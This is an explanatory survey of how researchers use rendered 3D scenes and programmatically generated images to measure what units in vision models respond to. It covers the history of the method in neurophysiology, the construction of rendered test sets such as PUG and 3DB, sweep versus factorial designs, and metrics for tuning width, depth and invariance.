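# Rendered 3D scenes and parametrically controlled images for probing what units in vision models respond to

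## What unit tuning is and why test images need controlled variation

Parametrically controlled images are test pictures whose content a researcher sets numerically, such as the angle of an object, the direction of the light, the texture of a surface or the background. The simplest are flat drawings generated by a short program. More elaborate ones are views of a 3D scene, rendered by the kind of software used for video games and animated films. Researchers use both to find out what vision models, the neural networks that process images, respond to. Neurophysiologists developed the method on cats and monkeys before these networks existed, and most of the vocabulary comes from their work.

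### Units and tuning curves

A vision model receives an image as a grid of numbers, the amounts of red, green and blue at each pixel. These numbers pass through a series of layers, each of which computes new numbers from the previous ones. A unit is one scalar output inside the network that an experimenter can record, such as the output of a single artificial neuron. A channel of a convolutional network is also a unit. It applies one small filter at every position in the image, which produces a map of values, and the experimenter usually keeps the largest or the average. Other units are the class score, which is the model's final number for a label such as "Labrador", and a feature of a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a layer's activity as a sum of many possible patterns, only a few of them active at once.

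The unit's activation, or response, is its value for a given input image. Measuring it takes little compute, and a fixed network normally gives the same value for the same image.

A factor is one property of a scene that an experimenter can set independently of the others, such as pose, light direction, texture, size or background. To get a tuning curve, the experimenter steps one factor through its values, records the unit's response at each step and plots the result. *Neural tuning and representational geometry*, a 2021 paper on how neuroscientists describe neural codes, defines the curve in the same way for living neurons, and notes that it is often bell-shaped. *Neural tuning and representational geometry* (2021) also gives the standard idealisation, in which each neuron has a Gaussian curve with its own peak. For an angle θ such a curve is

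$$r(\theta) = r_0 + c\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{(\theta-\theta_0)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

where θ₀ is the angle that gives the strongest response (the "preferred" angle), σ is the width of the bell, c is its height and r₀ is the response far from the peak. Nothing obliges a unit to behave like this. Real curves can have two peaks, or none.

Selectivity is how much more strongly a unit responds to some values of a factor than to others. Invariance is how little its response changes when the factor changes. Both are defined for a particular unit and a particular factor, so one unit can be highly selective for shape and invariant to size. A flat tuning curve alone is poor evidence of invariance, because a unit that never responds to anything has a flat curve too. Showing invariance also requires images of other objects to which the unit responds less.

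### The "dog head" unit

*Zoom In*, an essay on studying individual neurons in an image classifier, describes how the network detects a dog head by combining eyes, snout, fur and tongue. Suppose a researcher finds a unit that seems to detect dog heads in this way. The researcher runs a few hundred thousand photographs through the network and looks at the twenty that activate the unit most. All twenty show a dog's head, so the researcher labels the unit "dog head".

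But the twenty dogs are also facing the camera, on grass, in daylight, because that is how people photograph dogs. The label may be right, but the unit would have the same top twenty images if it responded to a snout and ignored the rest of the head, to the short fur on dogs' faces, to two dark spots above a third, or even to a lawn with something brown in the middle.

More photographs help less than one might expect. Write f(view, ground) for the unit's response, and suppose the collection holds dogs seen from the front on grass and dogs seen in profile on an indoor floor. The gap between the two kinds of picture splits into two parts:

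$$f(\text{front, grass}) - f(\text{profile, floor}) = \big[f(\text{front, grass}) - f(\text{front, floor})\big] + \big[f(\text{front, floor}) - f(\text{profile, floor})\big]$$

The first bracket is the effect of the ground and the second is the effect of the view. Both contain f(front, floor), the response to a dog facing the camera indoors. Without that picture, we can't tell how much of the gap comes from the grass, no matter how many pictures of the other two kinds we collect. Even if we found a photograph of a dog facing the camera indoors, the dog, its distance from the camera and the lighting would probably be different too.

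With a 3D model of a dog, the missing picture is a matter of changing one setting. The researcher fixes a baseline (this dog, frontal view, lawn, midday sun) and varies one factor while everything else stays put, which makes a one-factor sweep. Say the activation is 9 from the front, 8 with the head turned by 30°, 3 at 60° and close to 0 in profile. Then the unit is selective for view, and "dog head" was too broad. Say the activation stays near 9 when tiles replace the lawn, and an empty lawn gives 0. Then the grass was a bystander. If grey plastic in place of fur brings the activation down to 2, the fur matters as well. (These numbers are invented.)

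A sweep of one factor only describes how the unit responds around the baseline. A lawn in the background might not affect the unit's response to a frontal head but greatly change its response to a profile, which shows less of the face. Researchers call this an interaction, meaning that the effect of one factor depends on the value of another. Detecting it requires images that change both factors together.

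### Where test images come from

A renderer is a program that makes such pictures from a description of a scene. The description includes a mesh, which gives an object's shape as a list of points in space and the triangles that join them. The material sets the surface's colour and shininess, and often includes a flat picture that wraps around the mesh. Lights have a direction, a colour and a strength, and the camera has a position, an aim and a field of view. The background is either a picture or more 3D scenery. For each pixel, the renderer works out which surface is visible from the camera and how much light that surface sends towards it. The output is an ordinary digital image called a render, and the numbers that fully specify the scene are called scene parameters.

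Changing one scene parameter can change several properties of the image. Turning the dog's head also alters its outline, the amount of visible fur and the shadow on the grass. Moving the sun alters the average brightness of the whole image. A sweep over view therefore rules out the lawn as an explanation for a change in a unit's response, but it does not by itself rule out an increase in the number of brown pixels.

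Photographs resemble the images that models process in use, but they are hard to edit. *PUG* (2023), which introduces several large collections of rendered test images, gives viewpoint and time of day as examples of what is hard to change in a photograph. Images made by a program are less realistic, sometimes much less, but easier to control. They include flat drawings, such as a curve of a set radius, and 3D renders. A third source is the diffusion model, which generates an image by removing noise step by step, usually guided by a text prompt. Its images can look like photographs, and a prompt can ask for a dog in profile on tiles, but *PUG* points out that generative models do not always follow the whole prompt.

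### From bars of light to rendered heads

In 1958, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel were recording from the visual cortex of cats using the same round spots of light and dark as earlier researchers, and the cells did not respond. *The life of the cortical column* recounts that when they slid a black dot into the instrument, a cell went off "like a machine gun". The cell was responding mainly to a faint line of shadow that changing the slide had cast across the cat's field of view.

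A line can be specified by numbers, such as its width, length and angle. In *Receptive fields of single neurones in the cat's striate cortex*, Hubel and Wiesel (1959) recorded the impulses of single cells with a fine tungsten electrode while they shone a slit of light 1° wide and 8° long onto the retina and rotated it step by step. One cell fired strongly when the slit was vertical and not at all when it was horizontal. As the slit neared vertical, the response appeared and rose quickly to its maximum. This relation between angle and response is effectively an orientation tuning curve, though Hubel and Wiesel didn't call it one.

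They could also explain the result using small spots of light, which had shown that light in a narrow upright strip excited the cell and light on either side of the strip inhibited it. A vertical slit filled the strip without covering the sides. A horizontal slit covered a little of the strip and more of the sides. A disc 8° across covered both the strip and the sides, and had no effect. The work was slow, and the findings rest on 45 cells that each took between two and nine hours to study.

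Bars and gratings worked well for studying the early stages of visual cortex. A grating is a pattern of stripes whose orientation, spacing and contrast can each be set as a number. Many cells further along the pathway respond little to bars or gratings, and nobody knows in advance which properties to vary for them. Desimone, Albright and colleagues (1984) faced this problem in *Stimulus-selective properties of inferior temporal neurons in the macaque*, when they tested 151 cells in the inferior temporal cortex (IT), a late stage that monkeys need for recognising objects. They used bars and 14 objects, including a plastic hand, a banana, a toy snake and some brushes. For 28 of the 66 cells that responded selectively, they could not work out which property caused the response. Such a cell might fire for a brush and a hand, but no simpler shape, colour or texture would produce the same response.

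One solution is to build complicated shapes from simple parts and keep a record of the parts. In *Shape Representation in Area V4*, Pasupathy and Connor (2001) used this method to study V4, an area midway along the pathway. They joined sharp corners, bulges and dents into 366 closed outlines and measured how each of 109 cells responded to the whole set. One cell fired for crescents, triangles, teardrops and four-pronged shapes. These shapes belong to no obvious category, but they all had a convex projection at the lower left, and the cell responded most strongly when the projection was sharp. If the only stimuli had been a triangle and a few circles, it would have been reasonable to conclude that the cell responded specifically to triangles. The result does not describe V4 as a whole, because Pasupathy and Connor picked cells that already seemed sensitive to complex shape and often passed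 over those that seemed to respond only to the orientation of bars.

In a second experiment, Desimone and colleagues studied cells that responded to faces, using slides of a monkey's head at angles from the front (0°) through profile to the back (180°). One cell responded most to the front view and less as the head turned away, while another responded to the profile and not to the front. They then tried to find the critical feature for each cell, much as one would with the "dog head" unit. Removing the eyes, the snout or the colour each reduced the front-view cell's response by about 40%, and scrambling the parts of the face eliminated most of its response. For the profile cell, they filled the outline of the head with plain grey, with fur, and with the features of a frontal face. The cell responded to none of these, so neither the outline nor the fur was enough to drive it.

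Desimone and colleagues' slides also show the limits of photographs. The researchers used filters to equalise average brightness, but the human face was larger than the monkey's. The front-view cell responded less to the human face, and they acknowledged that size might explain part of the difference.

By 1995 computer graphics could remove this kind of doubt. Logothetis, Pauls and Poggio, in *Shape representation in the inferior temporal cortex of monkeys*, invented objects that no monkey had ever seen. Some looked like bent wire, made by a program that generated a chain of points in space and ran a thin tube through them. Others were lumpy blobs, made by pulling bumps out of the surface of a sphere built from small triangles. Two monkeys spent months learning to recognise some of these objects from every side. The experimenters then recorded from IT cells, mostly with objects that the animals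 already knew from any viewpoint. A session used thirty views of one object, 12° apart, and 60 to 120 different objects as distractors.

Of 796 cells that responded to visual stimuli, 61 were tuned to one or two views of an object. Their responses fell off in a bell shape around the best view, with an average standard deviation of about 29°. Only three cells responded to a particular object from any viewpoint. Logothetis and colleagues report that one of these three responded more weakly to all 120 distractors than to its preferred object, a comparison that is necessary to support a claim of invariance.

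The distractors also helped test whether one cell was just detecting an inverted "V" in the wire. All the views that excited the cell contained this shape, but so did several distractors that did not excite it. Logothetis and colleagues called this argument qualitative and left open that some combination of features simpler than a whole view might account for the responses.

Physiologists still work this way. In *Dynamics of 3D view invariance in monkey inferotemporal cortex*, Ratan Murty and Arun (2015) found that IT neurons are at first sensitive to an object's viewpoint and only later in the response encode its identity regardless of view, so a neuron's tuning curve can depend on when its response is measured. In *Integration of head and body orientations in the macaque superior temporal sulcus*, Zafirova and Vogels (2025) posed a computer-generated monkey with its head and body at many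 angles and found neurons selective for particular combinations of the two. Varying only the head angle could not have revealed this interaction.

### What carried over to networks

Nearly all of these methods also work on artificial networks, which need no electrode. Tripp (2016), in *Similarities and differences between stimulus tuning in the inferotemporal visual cortex*, built a wire object like those of 1995 in a 3D design program, took models of a human head and a scooter from an online library, and rendered all three as they turned about a vertical axis. Tripp included the scooter because it was one of the categories the networks had been trained on, whereas a bent wire resembles nothing in their training photographs. Tripp also used measures from the work on neurons, computing the range of sizes over which a unit keeps at least half its peak response, and a "tuning depth" for heads,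 which is the frontal response minus the profile response, divided by the sum of the two. *Curve Circuits* (2021) uses flat drawings instead, testing units with synthetic curves over a range of radii and orientations, much as Hubel and Wiesel varied the orientation of their slit.

Some aspects of physiology experiments have no exact counterpart in networks. Physiologists measure a stimulus in degrees of the visual field, but a network has only pixels, so Tripp compared ratios, such as the scatter of units' preferred positions relative to the width of their tuning curves. An ordinary feedforward network also computes each unit's response to an image only once, so it cannot show the shift from view to identity that Ratan Murty and Arun saw within a single response.

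## How rendered test images are built

To build a set of rendered test images, researchers collect 3D models of objects and surroundings. They choose which factors to vary and which values each one can take, then write a script that sets up every scene. A renderer draws the scenes, and the script saves each scene's parameters with its image as labels. Researchers can rarely render every combination of values, so what they can learn from the images depends mostly on which combinations they choose.

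### Collecting the objects

Photorealistic Unreal Graphics (PUG) is a family of datasets that researchers at Meta built with Unreal Engine, the software behind many video games. They bought some assets from the store of Epic Games, the engine's maker, and took others from Sketchfab, a website for sharing 3D models. PUG: Animals contains images of 70 animals, and PUG: ImageNet contains images of 724 objects from 151 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs used to train many image classifiers.

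Assets from such sites vary in size and orientation, and some include scenery. In *MAPS*, Galella, Wehrheim and colleagues (2026) describe their cleaning process in detail. They searched Sketchfab for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes and ended up with 2,618 meshes from 560 of them. Reviewers deleted display stands and split files containing several chairs into separate objects. A script then turned each object so that its heavier end pointed down, compared it with others of its class to get front and back right, centred it, and scaled it so that its furthest point lay 0.5 units from the centre. People fixed the remaining orientations by hand. Without this alignment, 0° might be a front view of one dog and a rear view of another, which would make the average of their tuning curves meaningless.

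Licences restrict how other researchers can use the meshes and rendered images. Galella and colleagues kept only meshes that anyone may redistribute, and published links to the rest. Meta released the PUG images for non-commercial use and forbids training generative models on them. If an asset's creator asks Meta to remove it, Meta will also stop hosting older versions of the dataset that contain it, so later researchers may be unable to get the exact images behind a published result.

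### From a request to an image

The PUG team used Unreal's editor to combine its assets into an environment with adjustable settings, then compiled the environment into a program that runs on a GPU server and waits for instructions. A researcher writes the settings for a scene in JSON, a plain-text format for named values, and a Python library sends them to the program. Another command freezes the scene and returns the image. According to *PUG*, rendering a 512×512-pixel image takes about one second on a V100, a data-centre GPU from 2017. Using 64 GPUs in parallel, the team rendered all of PUG: Animals in about an hour.

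Each image has a row in a table that lists its settings, so nobody has to look at the image to label it. For example, one row of PUG: Animals lists the background as "SaltFlats", the animal as "Wolf", the scale as 1.0, the camera angle as 45° and the texture as "Default".

In *3DB*, Leclerc, Salman and colleagues (2021) built a more general tool around Blender, a free 3D graphics program. The user supplies meshes and surroundings and picks a set of "controls", which are functions with adjustable parameters that change the scene, for example by rotating the object, moving the camera or replacing a texture. Some controls change the finished image instead, for example by adding blur or noise. A "search policy" determines which scenes to render. The simplest policy tries every combination on a grid of parameter values, but users can write their own. 3DB runs the vision model on each image and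 logs the model's output together with the settings.

Users can also write new controls. Leclerc and colleagues wrote one that fills a coffee mug with any mixture of water, milk and coffee, because they suspected that a classifier was relying on the drink to recognise the mug. One of them went from this idea to a finished experiment in less than a day. Rendering was slower than in PUG, at about 15 seconds per image for complex surroundings. They still produced around 100 images per second, which means some 1,500 renders were running at once.

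*LychSim* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses Unreal Engine 5, as PUG did, and aims to let researchers work with the engine without learning it. Short Python commands add an object, move it or take a picture. Other commands return the distance to the surface at each pixel, the outline of each object and the fraction of each object hidden by others. LychSim also supports the Model Context Protocol, a standard way for language models to use outside software. This lets a language model furnish a room from a written description, check the result from several cameras and move misplaced objects. Programs can use the same interfaces to search for scenes on which a vision model fails.

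Some simulators are built to answer a single question. *SpaRRTa* (Kargin, Jasiński and colleagues, 2026) tests whether vision models represent whether one object is to the left of, to the right of, in front of or behind another. Its script places objects at random in an Unreal scene, points the camera at them and checks that every asset has loaded. It then discards any scene in which the direction from one object to the other is within 15° of a diagonal, since people could disagree about whether such an object is in front or to the left. If all directions are equally likely, this removes a third of the scenes.

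### Sweeping one factor or crossing them all

PUG: Animals is a full factorial design. It contains every combination of 70 animals, 64 backgrounds, 3 sizes, 4 textures and 4 camera angles:

$$70 \times 64 \times 3 \times 4 \times 4 = 215{,}040 \text{ images}$$

PUG: ImageNet consists of one-factor sweeps. For each object, the team changed the background 64 times, the camera's orientation 18 times, the object's orientation 18 times, the size 6 times, the texture 9 times and the light 7 times. The numbers of values add up where those of PUG: Animals multiply:

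$$724 \times (64 + 18 + 18 + 6 + 9 + 7) = 724 \times 122 = 88{,}328 \text{ images}$$

Crossing all of these factors would be far more expensive. If the default size counts as a seventh value, the total is

$$724 \times 64 \times 18 \times 18 \times 7 \times 9 \times 7 \approx 6.6 \text{ billion images}$$

At one image per second on each of 64 GPUs, this would take about 1,200 days, or more than three years, while the sweeps take 23 minutes. The 1,200-day estimate includes only rotations about one axis at a time, with six angles for each of three axes, which gives 18 orientations each for the camera and the object. Combining the three axes would give 216 orientations each, and the job would take about 470 years.

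Sweeps can therefore cover many objects and factors, but they can't show interactions between factors. They can also mislead when a unit barely responds to the baseline image. Suppose a unit responds to a snout seen from the side, and the baseline is a frontal view. Its activation will be nearly zero on every background and at every size, and the flat curves will look like invariance.

A full factorial set can reveal a unit that responds only to a large animal seen from the side. Researchers can also measure the effect of the background at each size, texture and camera angle to check whether it changes. They can train a model on some combinations and test it on the rest, as in PUG. The drawback is that each factor gets few values. Three sizes and four camera angles are enough to detect an effect, but not to trace the shape of a tuning curve.

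The rotation steps in PUG: ImageNet are also coarse. The object turns about its vertical axis to 0°, 45°, 135°, 180°, 225° and 270°, so no image shows it between 45° and 135°. A unit that peaks at 90°, with a tuning curve as wide as those of the monkey cells in Logothetis and colleagues' work (σ ≈ 29°), would reach only about 30% of its maximum at the two nearest angles, since exp(−45²/(2·29²)) ≈ 0.30.

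### Cheaper compromises

To study two factors, researchers can cross them and hold the rest fixed. Arnould, Khazem and Ali Mehenni (2025) do this in *BYO-Eval*, using Blender scenes of chess pieces and playing cards to find out where vision-language models miscount or misplace objects. The user lists in a text file which settings vary and which stay constant. To study counting in blurred pictures, for example, they cross one to four objects with five levels of blur and make five or ten images of each combination, for a total of 100 or 200. Those images can show whether number and blur interact, but not whether blur interacts with camera angle, because the camera angle is fixed.

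Another check is to follow the sweeps with a set of images in which everything varies. *Beyond the Training Cameras* (2026) tests how vision models represent the direction from which a camera sees a pair of objects. It keeps the cameras and the objects' positions fixed and re-renders the views, changing only the light's position, only the objects' colours or only the floor. Another set varies shapes, colours, floor and light at random. If a result holds in every sweep but fails in the random set, an interaction between factors is one likely reason.

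Galella and colleagues vary nine factors at once: four for the camera, three for the light and two for the background colour. A grid with only three values per factor would need 3⁹ = 19,683 images per object. They use 5,000, chosen by Latin hypercube sampling, which divides each factor's range into 5,000 equal slices, uses every slice once and pairs the slices of different factors at random. Each factor takes 5,000 different values, and the factors are almost uncorrelated, so a regression can estimate the contribution of each one and of each pair. However, any two images differ in all nine factors, so there is no controlled pair to compare, and the estimates depend on the form of the regression. For example, a regression with only linear and quadratic terms will miss a narrow peak.

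*Synthetic Designed Experiments for Diagnosing Vision Model Failures* (Sarkar, 2026) proposes fractional factorial designs, which industrial and agricultural researchers have long used to reduce the number of trials. If five factors have two values each, covering every combination would take 32 images. Sarkar proposes eight and states that these are enough to separate the effects of the five factors.

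That is true only if no two factors interact. Eight images can cover every combination of three factors, A, B and C. The settings of the other two factors then have to be determined by these three, for example as D = A×B and E = A×C. But then an interaction between A and B can't be told apart from an effect of D, and no other choice of eight images avoids this kind of problem. Sixteen images can avoid it, as long as interactions involve only two factors. Sarkar's first two experiments don't test the eight-image plan either, since they diagnose models on 5,000 and 400 images.

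### Scenes that get harder step by step

PUG: SPAR, a set of 43,560 images for testing vision-language models, adds content to the scene in stages. Some images show only a background, chosen from 10. Others add one of 32 animals at the left, right, top or bottom, and others add a second animal. Some scenes include animals with unusual surfaces, such as a blue elephant and a red camel. At each stage the model has to pick the right caption from a list. *PUG* explains that a model may get "an elephant on the left and a camel on the right" wrong because it doesn't interpret "left" correctly or because it didn't detect the camel. If it can already name both animals, the second explanation becomes unlikely.

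But the list of captions also grows with the scene, from 10 for backgrounds to 320 for one animal and 10,240 for two animals with their positions, so accuracy would probably fall even if the added content were no harder to recognize. The PUG team also ran a version in which the model chooses between only two captions, the correct one and one with the animals or their surfaces swapped. Guessing is then right 50% of the time at every stage.

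PUG: SPAR crosses all its factors with one exception. In scenes with two differently coloured animals, the blue one is always on the left, as is the grass-covered animal in scenes that pair grass with stone. From the coloured scenes alone, a researcher can't tell whether a unit is responding to blue things or to things on the left.

### When one setting changes more than one thing

Changing the background is the change most likely to alter other factors too. In 3DB, the usual background is a panoramic photograph that records brightness over a very wide range. Blender also uses this photograph to light the object. This makes the picture look natural, but it means that moving a mug from a field to a workshop changes its lighting as well as its surroundings. PUG's 64 backgrounds include "TokyoDay" and "TokyoNight", whose names imply different lighting. *PUG* argues that if a model recognises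 an elephant on a road but not in a museum, the change of background must have caused the failure. This is right only if "background" includes the museum's lighting. Galella and colleagues avoid the problem by using a plain colour as the background and setting the light separately, but their scenes don't resemble anything in the real world.

Scanned objects have a similar flaw. 3D scanners work from photographs, and they tend to record reflections as part of the object's colour, so the recorded highlight stays in place when the experimenter moves the light. Leclerc and colleagues found this problem in their scanned objects. They adjusted the surfaces by hand but still had the most trouble with metal objects.

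Sarkar tried to detect such leaks from a model's responses alone, using two generators that made simple drawings of coloured shapes. One generator kept all factors separate. In the other, the drawing style also changed the size of the shape, so a rough style enlarged it by 30% and a sketchy one shrank it by 21%. Sarkar used the F-statistic, which compares how much a model's error differs between the values of a factor with how much it differs within each value. With the faulty generator, F rose from 2.4 to 7.1 for style and fell from 11.4 to 3.6 for size. But F also fell from 8.7 to 4.6 for shape, which had nothing to do with the leak. The test also needs a clean generator for comparison, and with a game engine there usually isn't one. Measuring the image directly, for example its average brightness or the number of pixels the object covers, is simpler and works for any renderer.

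### Baselines, placement and the supply of objects

In PUG: ImageNet, most sweeps use a bare salt flat, the plainest of the 64 backgrounds, but the light sweep uses an opera house. Its seven values are colours (white, blue, green, red, cyan, magenta and yellow), although *PUG* describes them as light intensities. Every classifier in the paper's main comparison had its lowest accuracy on these images, but the opera house could be part of the reason. A fair comparison for an object under red light is the same object under white light in the same place.

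When a script places an object in a scene, the object can hover above the ground, sink into it or overlap a wall. Ma and colleagues store a point at the bottom centre of each object so that the script can stand it on the floor. If a new object would overlap something, the user can set LychSim to place it anyway, skip it or nudge it to a free spot. Nudging is convenient but risky in a sweep because it changes the object's position, so the labels should record the final position, not the requested one. Language models that arrange scenes still make placement mistakes. In one case, a model left a vase in mid-air, then detected the error in a screenshot and corrected it.

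Something in the scene can also block the camera's view of the object. The PUG team did not filter out such images, so if a pillar hid a bicycle on one background, the effect would look like sensitivity to that background. LychSim reports what fraction of each object is hidden, so these images can be dropped.

Galella and colleagues kept the camera at least one unit from the centre of the object to keep it from ending up inside the mesh. For each of their 2,618 meshes, they then searched for a scene in which a standard classifier named the object correctly. Three classifiers all failed on the same five meshes, mostly long, thin objects such as a bullet train and a chain. Scaling by the furthest point had made these objects so thin that they covered few pixels even at the closest allowed distance. When the camera could come closer, one of the classifiers recognised all five.

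A mesh that passes this check is usable but may not represent its class. PUG: ImageNet has fewer than five objects per class on average, and Galella and colleagues have a median of four. PUG: Animals uses the same elephant model in every elephant image. With so few examples, a weak response to "mug" may be due to one unusual mug. For example, a classifier correctly named 3DB's single mug in only 13% of easy views on a white background, compared with 42% for ImageNet's photographs of mugs.

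The supply of 3D models also varies by kind of object. Galella and colleagues cover more than 80% of ImageNet's classes of furniture, vehicles and musical instruments, but only about 13% of its mammals. They found suitable models for five of ImageNet's 118 dog breeds. Someone who wants to test a "dog head" unit on many breeds would have to commission 3D models for most of them.

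## How responses become tuning curves and invariance scores

A tuning curve takes seven steps to measure. For the "dog head" unit and the angle of the dog, they are:

1. Pick the unit and its layer. Note whether the recording comes before or after the layer's nonlinearity, which in many networks is a function that turns negative values into zero.
2. Fix a baseline scene to which the unit responds well, such as one dog facing the camera on a lawn at midday.
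3. Sweep one factor. Turn the dog from −90° to 90° in steps of 15°, leave everything else alone, and run the 13 renders through the network.
4. Pool. The unit usually has a value at each of many places in the image, so keep the largest or the average.
5. Repeat with other 3D models of dogs (the assets) and average the responses at each angle.
6. Plot the average against the angle, with the curves for individual dogs behind it.
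7. Put control images and control units through the same steps.

In symbols, let $x_{a,v}$ be the render of asset $a$ with the factor at value $v$, and let $h_p$ be the unit's value at place $p$. With $A$ assets, the tuning curve is

$$r(v) = \frac{1}{A}\sum_{a=1}^{A} \operatorname{pool}_p\, h_p(x_{a,v})$$

Control images show other objects, such as cats and mugs. A control unit is another unit in the same layer with a similar peak response. If the unit being studied and its control both lose a third of their response at dusk, the darker image is a more likely explanation than anything specific to dog heads. Mohan, Naganoor and colleagues (2026), in *IRIS*, add two controls to their study of how networks respond to grating orientation. They shuffle the orientation labels to see how selective a unit could look by chance, and measure the same network before training.

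### Pooling over positions and tokens

For a convolutional channel, the result can depend on whether responses are summarized by their maximum or their average over positions. Suppose an object covers 16 of the 256 positions in the channel's map, and the channel's response is 8 at each of them and 0 elsewhere. The maximum is 8 and the average is 0.5. Doubling the object's width and height makes it cover 64 positions, which raises the average to 2 but leaves the maximum at 8. With average pooling, the channel looks tuned to size even though its response at each position on the object is still 8.

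Maximum pooling has the opposite weakness. When the object moves left, the peak of the map moves with it and the maximum stays the same, so the channel looks invariant to position. *Invariance Measures for Neural Networks* (Quiroga, Torrents-Barrena and colleagues, 2023) computes the variance at each position first and then averages the variances over the map, which makes the same channel sensitive to position. Both results are correct, but they describe different quantities. Units in fully connected layers have a single value per image, so they need no pooling.

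A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and turns each one into a vector, called a token. Blocks of layers then pass information between tokens (attention) and transform each token separately (the MLP). Each block adds its output to a running vector for every token, called the residual stream. Mohan and colleagues point out that one could rotate the axes of the residual stream without changing what the network computes, so a single coordinate has no special status. Inside the MLP, a nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately, which fixes the axes and makes the neurons just after it better candidates for units. Vaithinathan Aravindan, Jha and Kulkarni (2025), in *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?*, instead recorded the MLP's final linear output, to which that argument doesn't apply.

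Mohan and colleagues average each unit's response over all patch tokens and leave out the class token, which gathers information about the whole image. Taking the maximum is riskier in a transformer than in a convolutional network. *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens in Vision Transformers* (Varma, Rufail and colleagues, 2026) reports that roughly 2% of the patch tokens in DINOv2, a widely used vision transformer, have unusually large vectors, or about five tokens in an image of 256 patches. These tokens tend to lie in the background. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (Jiang and Dravid, 2025) traces them to a small set of neurons in DINOv2 and CLIP, a model that matches images with text. For these neurons, the maximum could come from an empty background patch.

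Pooling only over the patches that an object covers, which can be found from the renderer's outline of the object, may miss part of a unit's response because attention moves information between patches. When Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues mapped a CLIP neuron's activation patch by patch, the high values did not line up well with the shapes in the picture. They suggest that earlier attention layers had mixed the tokens, and that the network may use background tokens to combine information. It is safer to look at the map for a few images before choosing how to pool.

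With a sparse autoencoder, the researcher first has to train the second network that defines the units. It turns a token's vector $\mathbf{x}$ into a list of feature values,

$$f(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}})+\mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}\big)$$

where $W_{\text{enc}}$, $\mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$ and $\mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}$ are learned numbers and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The researcher then pools each feature over tokens, as for a neuron. Mohan and colleagues trained one dictionary of 2,048 features for each layer they tested, using 256 photographs and no gratings. They turned each photograph by a random angle, because natural photographs contain some orientations more often than others and the dictionary would have inherited the bias.

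How the vectors are scaled also matters. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes subtracting the average vector and scaling every vector to length one before training. If test images are processed the same way, no feature changes when a token's vector only moves further from the average in the same direction. Varma and colleagues divide all vectors by the same number, which preserves such differences.

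### The width and depth of a curve

Half-height bandwidth is the range over which a unit keeps at least half its peak response. For size, Tripp measures it in octaves, or doublings, from the smaller half-height size to the larger:

$$B = \log_2\frac{s_{\text{large}}}{s_{\text{small}}}$$

A unit that responds at half its peak to stimulus sizes of 40 and 160 pixels has a bandwidth of 2 octaves. If the response is still above half its peak at the largest size tested, the measured range is only a lower limit on the bandwidth. This happened with some of the monkey neurons that Tripp compared with the networks.

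For angles, researchers usually give the distance from the peak to one half-height point. On a Gaussian curve with no floor, this half-width is $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln 2}\approx 1.18\sigma$, or about 34° for the average view-tuned cell that Logothetis and colleagues recorded in monkeys. When the curve has a floor, researchers must say what they are halving. If a unit's response varies between 6 and 10, it never reaches half the peak, which is 5, but it does reach the midpoint between floor and peak, which is 8.

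Mohan and colleagues measure from the floor. They fit a bell curve that wraps around, since a grating turned by 180° has the same orientation as before:

$$r(\theta)=b+A\,e^{\kappa[\cos 2(\theta-\theta_{\text{pref}})-1]},\qquad \text{half-width}=\tfrac12\arccos\!\left(1-\frac{\ln 2}{\kappa}\right)$$

Here $b$ is the floor, $A$ the height, $\theta_{\text{pref}}$ the preferred orientation and $\kappa$ the sharpness. The curve reaches half height for $\kappa$ down to about 0.35, but they assign a width of 90° to any unit with $\kappa$ below $\ln 2\approx0.69$, on the grounds that its curve never gets that low. A unit with $\kappa=0.6$ should get about 49°, so this rule exaggerates the width of some broadly tuned units. For an object's pose, which repeats only after 360°, the 2 and the ½ drop out.

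Tuning depth needs only two views. With $F$ for the frontal response and $P$ for the profile response,

$$D=\frac{F-P}{F+P}$$

A unit whose response is 9 to the front view and 1 to the profile has a depth of 0.8, and one that responds more strongly to the profile has a negative depth. The peak can fall between the two views, though. A unit that fires only when the head is turned by 45° has the same low response to both, so its depth is near 0.

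The formula also requires responses that are never negative. Firing rates never are, but many network activations can be. If $F=3$ and $P=-2$, the depth is 5, which is meaningless. For this reason, *Beyond Neural Activity Prediction* (2026), a study of models that predict activity in the mouse visual cortex, adapts its tuning measures to signed features. Mohan and colleagues subtract the lowest value of each curve. This is harmless for finding a preferred angle but would distort tuning depth. A unit that responds with 9 to the front view and 8 to the profile has a depth of 0.06. If 8 is the lowest value on its curve, subtracting it leaves 1 and 0, and the depth becomes 1.

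To use the whole curve, Mohan and colleagues treat each response as an arrow pointing in a direction set by the orientation, add the arrows, and divide the length of the sum by the total response:

$$\mathrm{OSI}=\frac{\left|\sum_k r(\theta_k)\,e^{2i\theta_k}\right|}{\sum_k r(\theta_k)}$$

The result is 1 if the unit responds to a single orientation and 0 if the curve is flat. For pose, $e^{i\theta}$ replaces $e^{2i\theta}$, so a unit that responds equally to the left and right profiles of a head, and to nothing in between, also gets 0 because its two arrows cancel, even though a plot of the curve would clearly show two peaks.

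### Scores for invariance and selectivity

To reward a steady response without rewarding a unit that responds to everything, Goodfellow, Le and colleagues (2009), in *Measuring Invariances in Deep Networks*, compare two firing rates. They say that unit $i$ "fires" when its activation exceeds a threshold, which they set so that the unit fires for 1% of randomly chosen images. This is the global rate, $G(i)=0.01$. They then find a set $Z$ of images that drive the unit almost as strongly as possible, make a set $T(z)$ of transformed versions of each, and compute the fraction for which the unit fires:

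$$L(i)=\frac{1}{|Z|}\sum_{z\in Z}\frac{1}{|T(z)|}\sum_{x\in T(z)}f_i(x),\qquad S(i)=\frac{L(i)}{G(i)}$$

$f_i(x)$ is 1 if the unit fires and 0 otherwise. If the "dog head" unit fires for 7 of the 13 views in the sweep, then $L=0.54$ and $S=54$, out of a maximum of 100. A unit that is always on has $L=G=1$ and scores 1. Since some units signal a feature with a low value, Goodfellow and colleagues also try the activation with its sign reversed and keep the better score. To score a whole network, they average only the best-scoring units, for example the top 20%, because some units may encode identity and others position.

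Quiroga and colleagues object that nobody has justified the 1%, and that a firing threshold makes little sense for modern networks. The threshold also discards information, since a unit whose response falls from 10 to 4 counts as perfectly steady if the threshold is 3.

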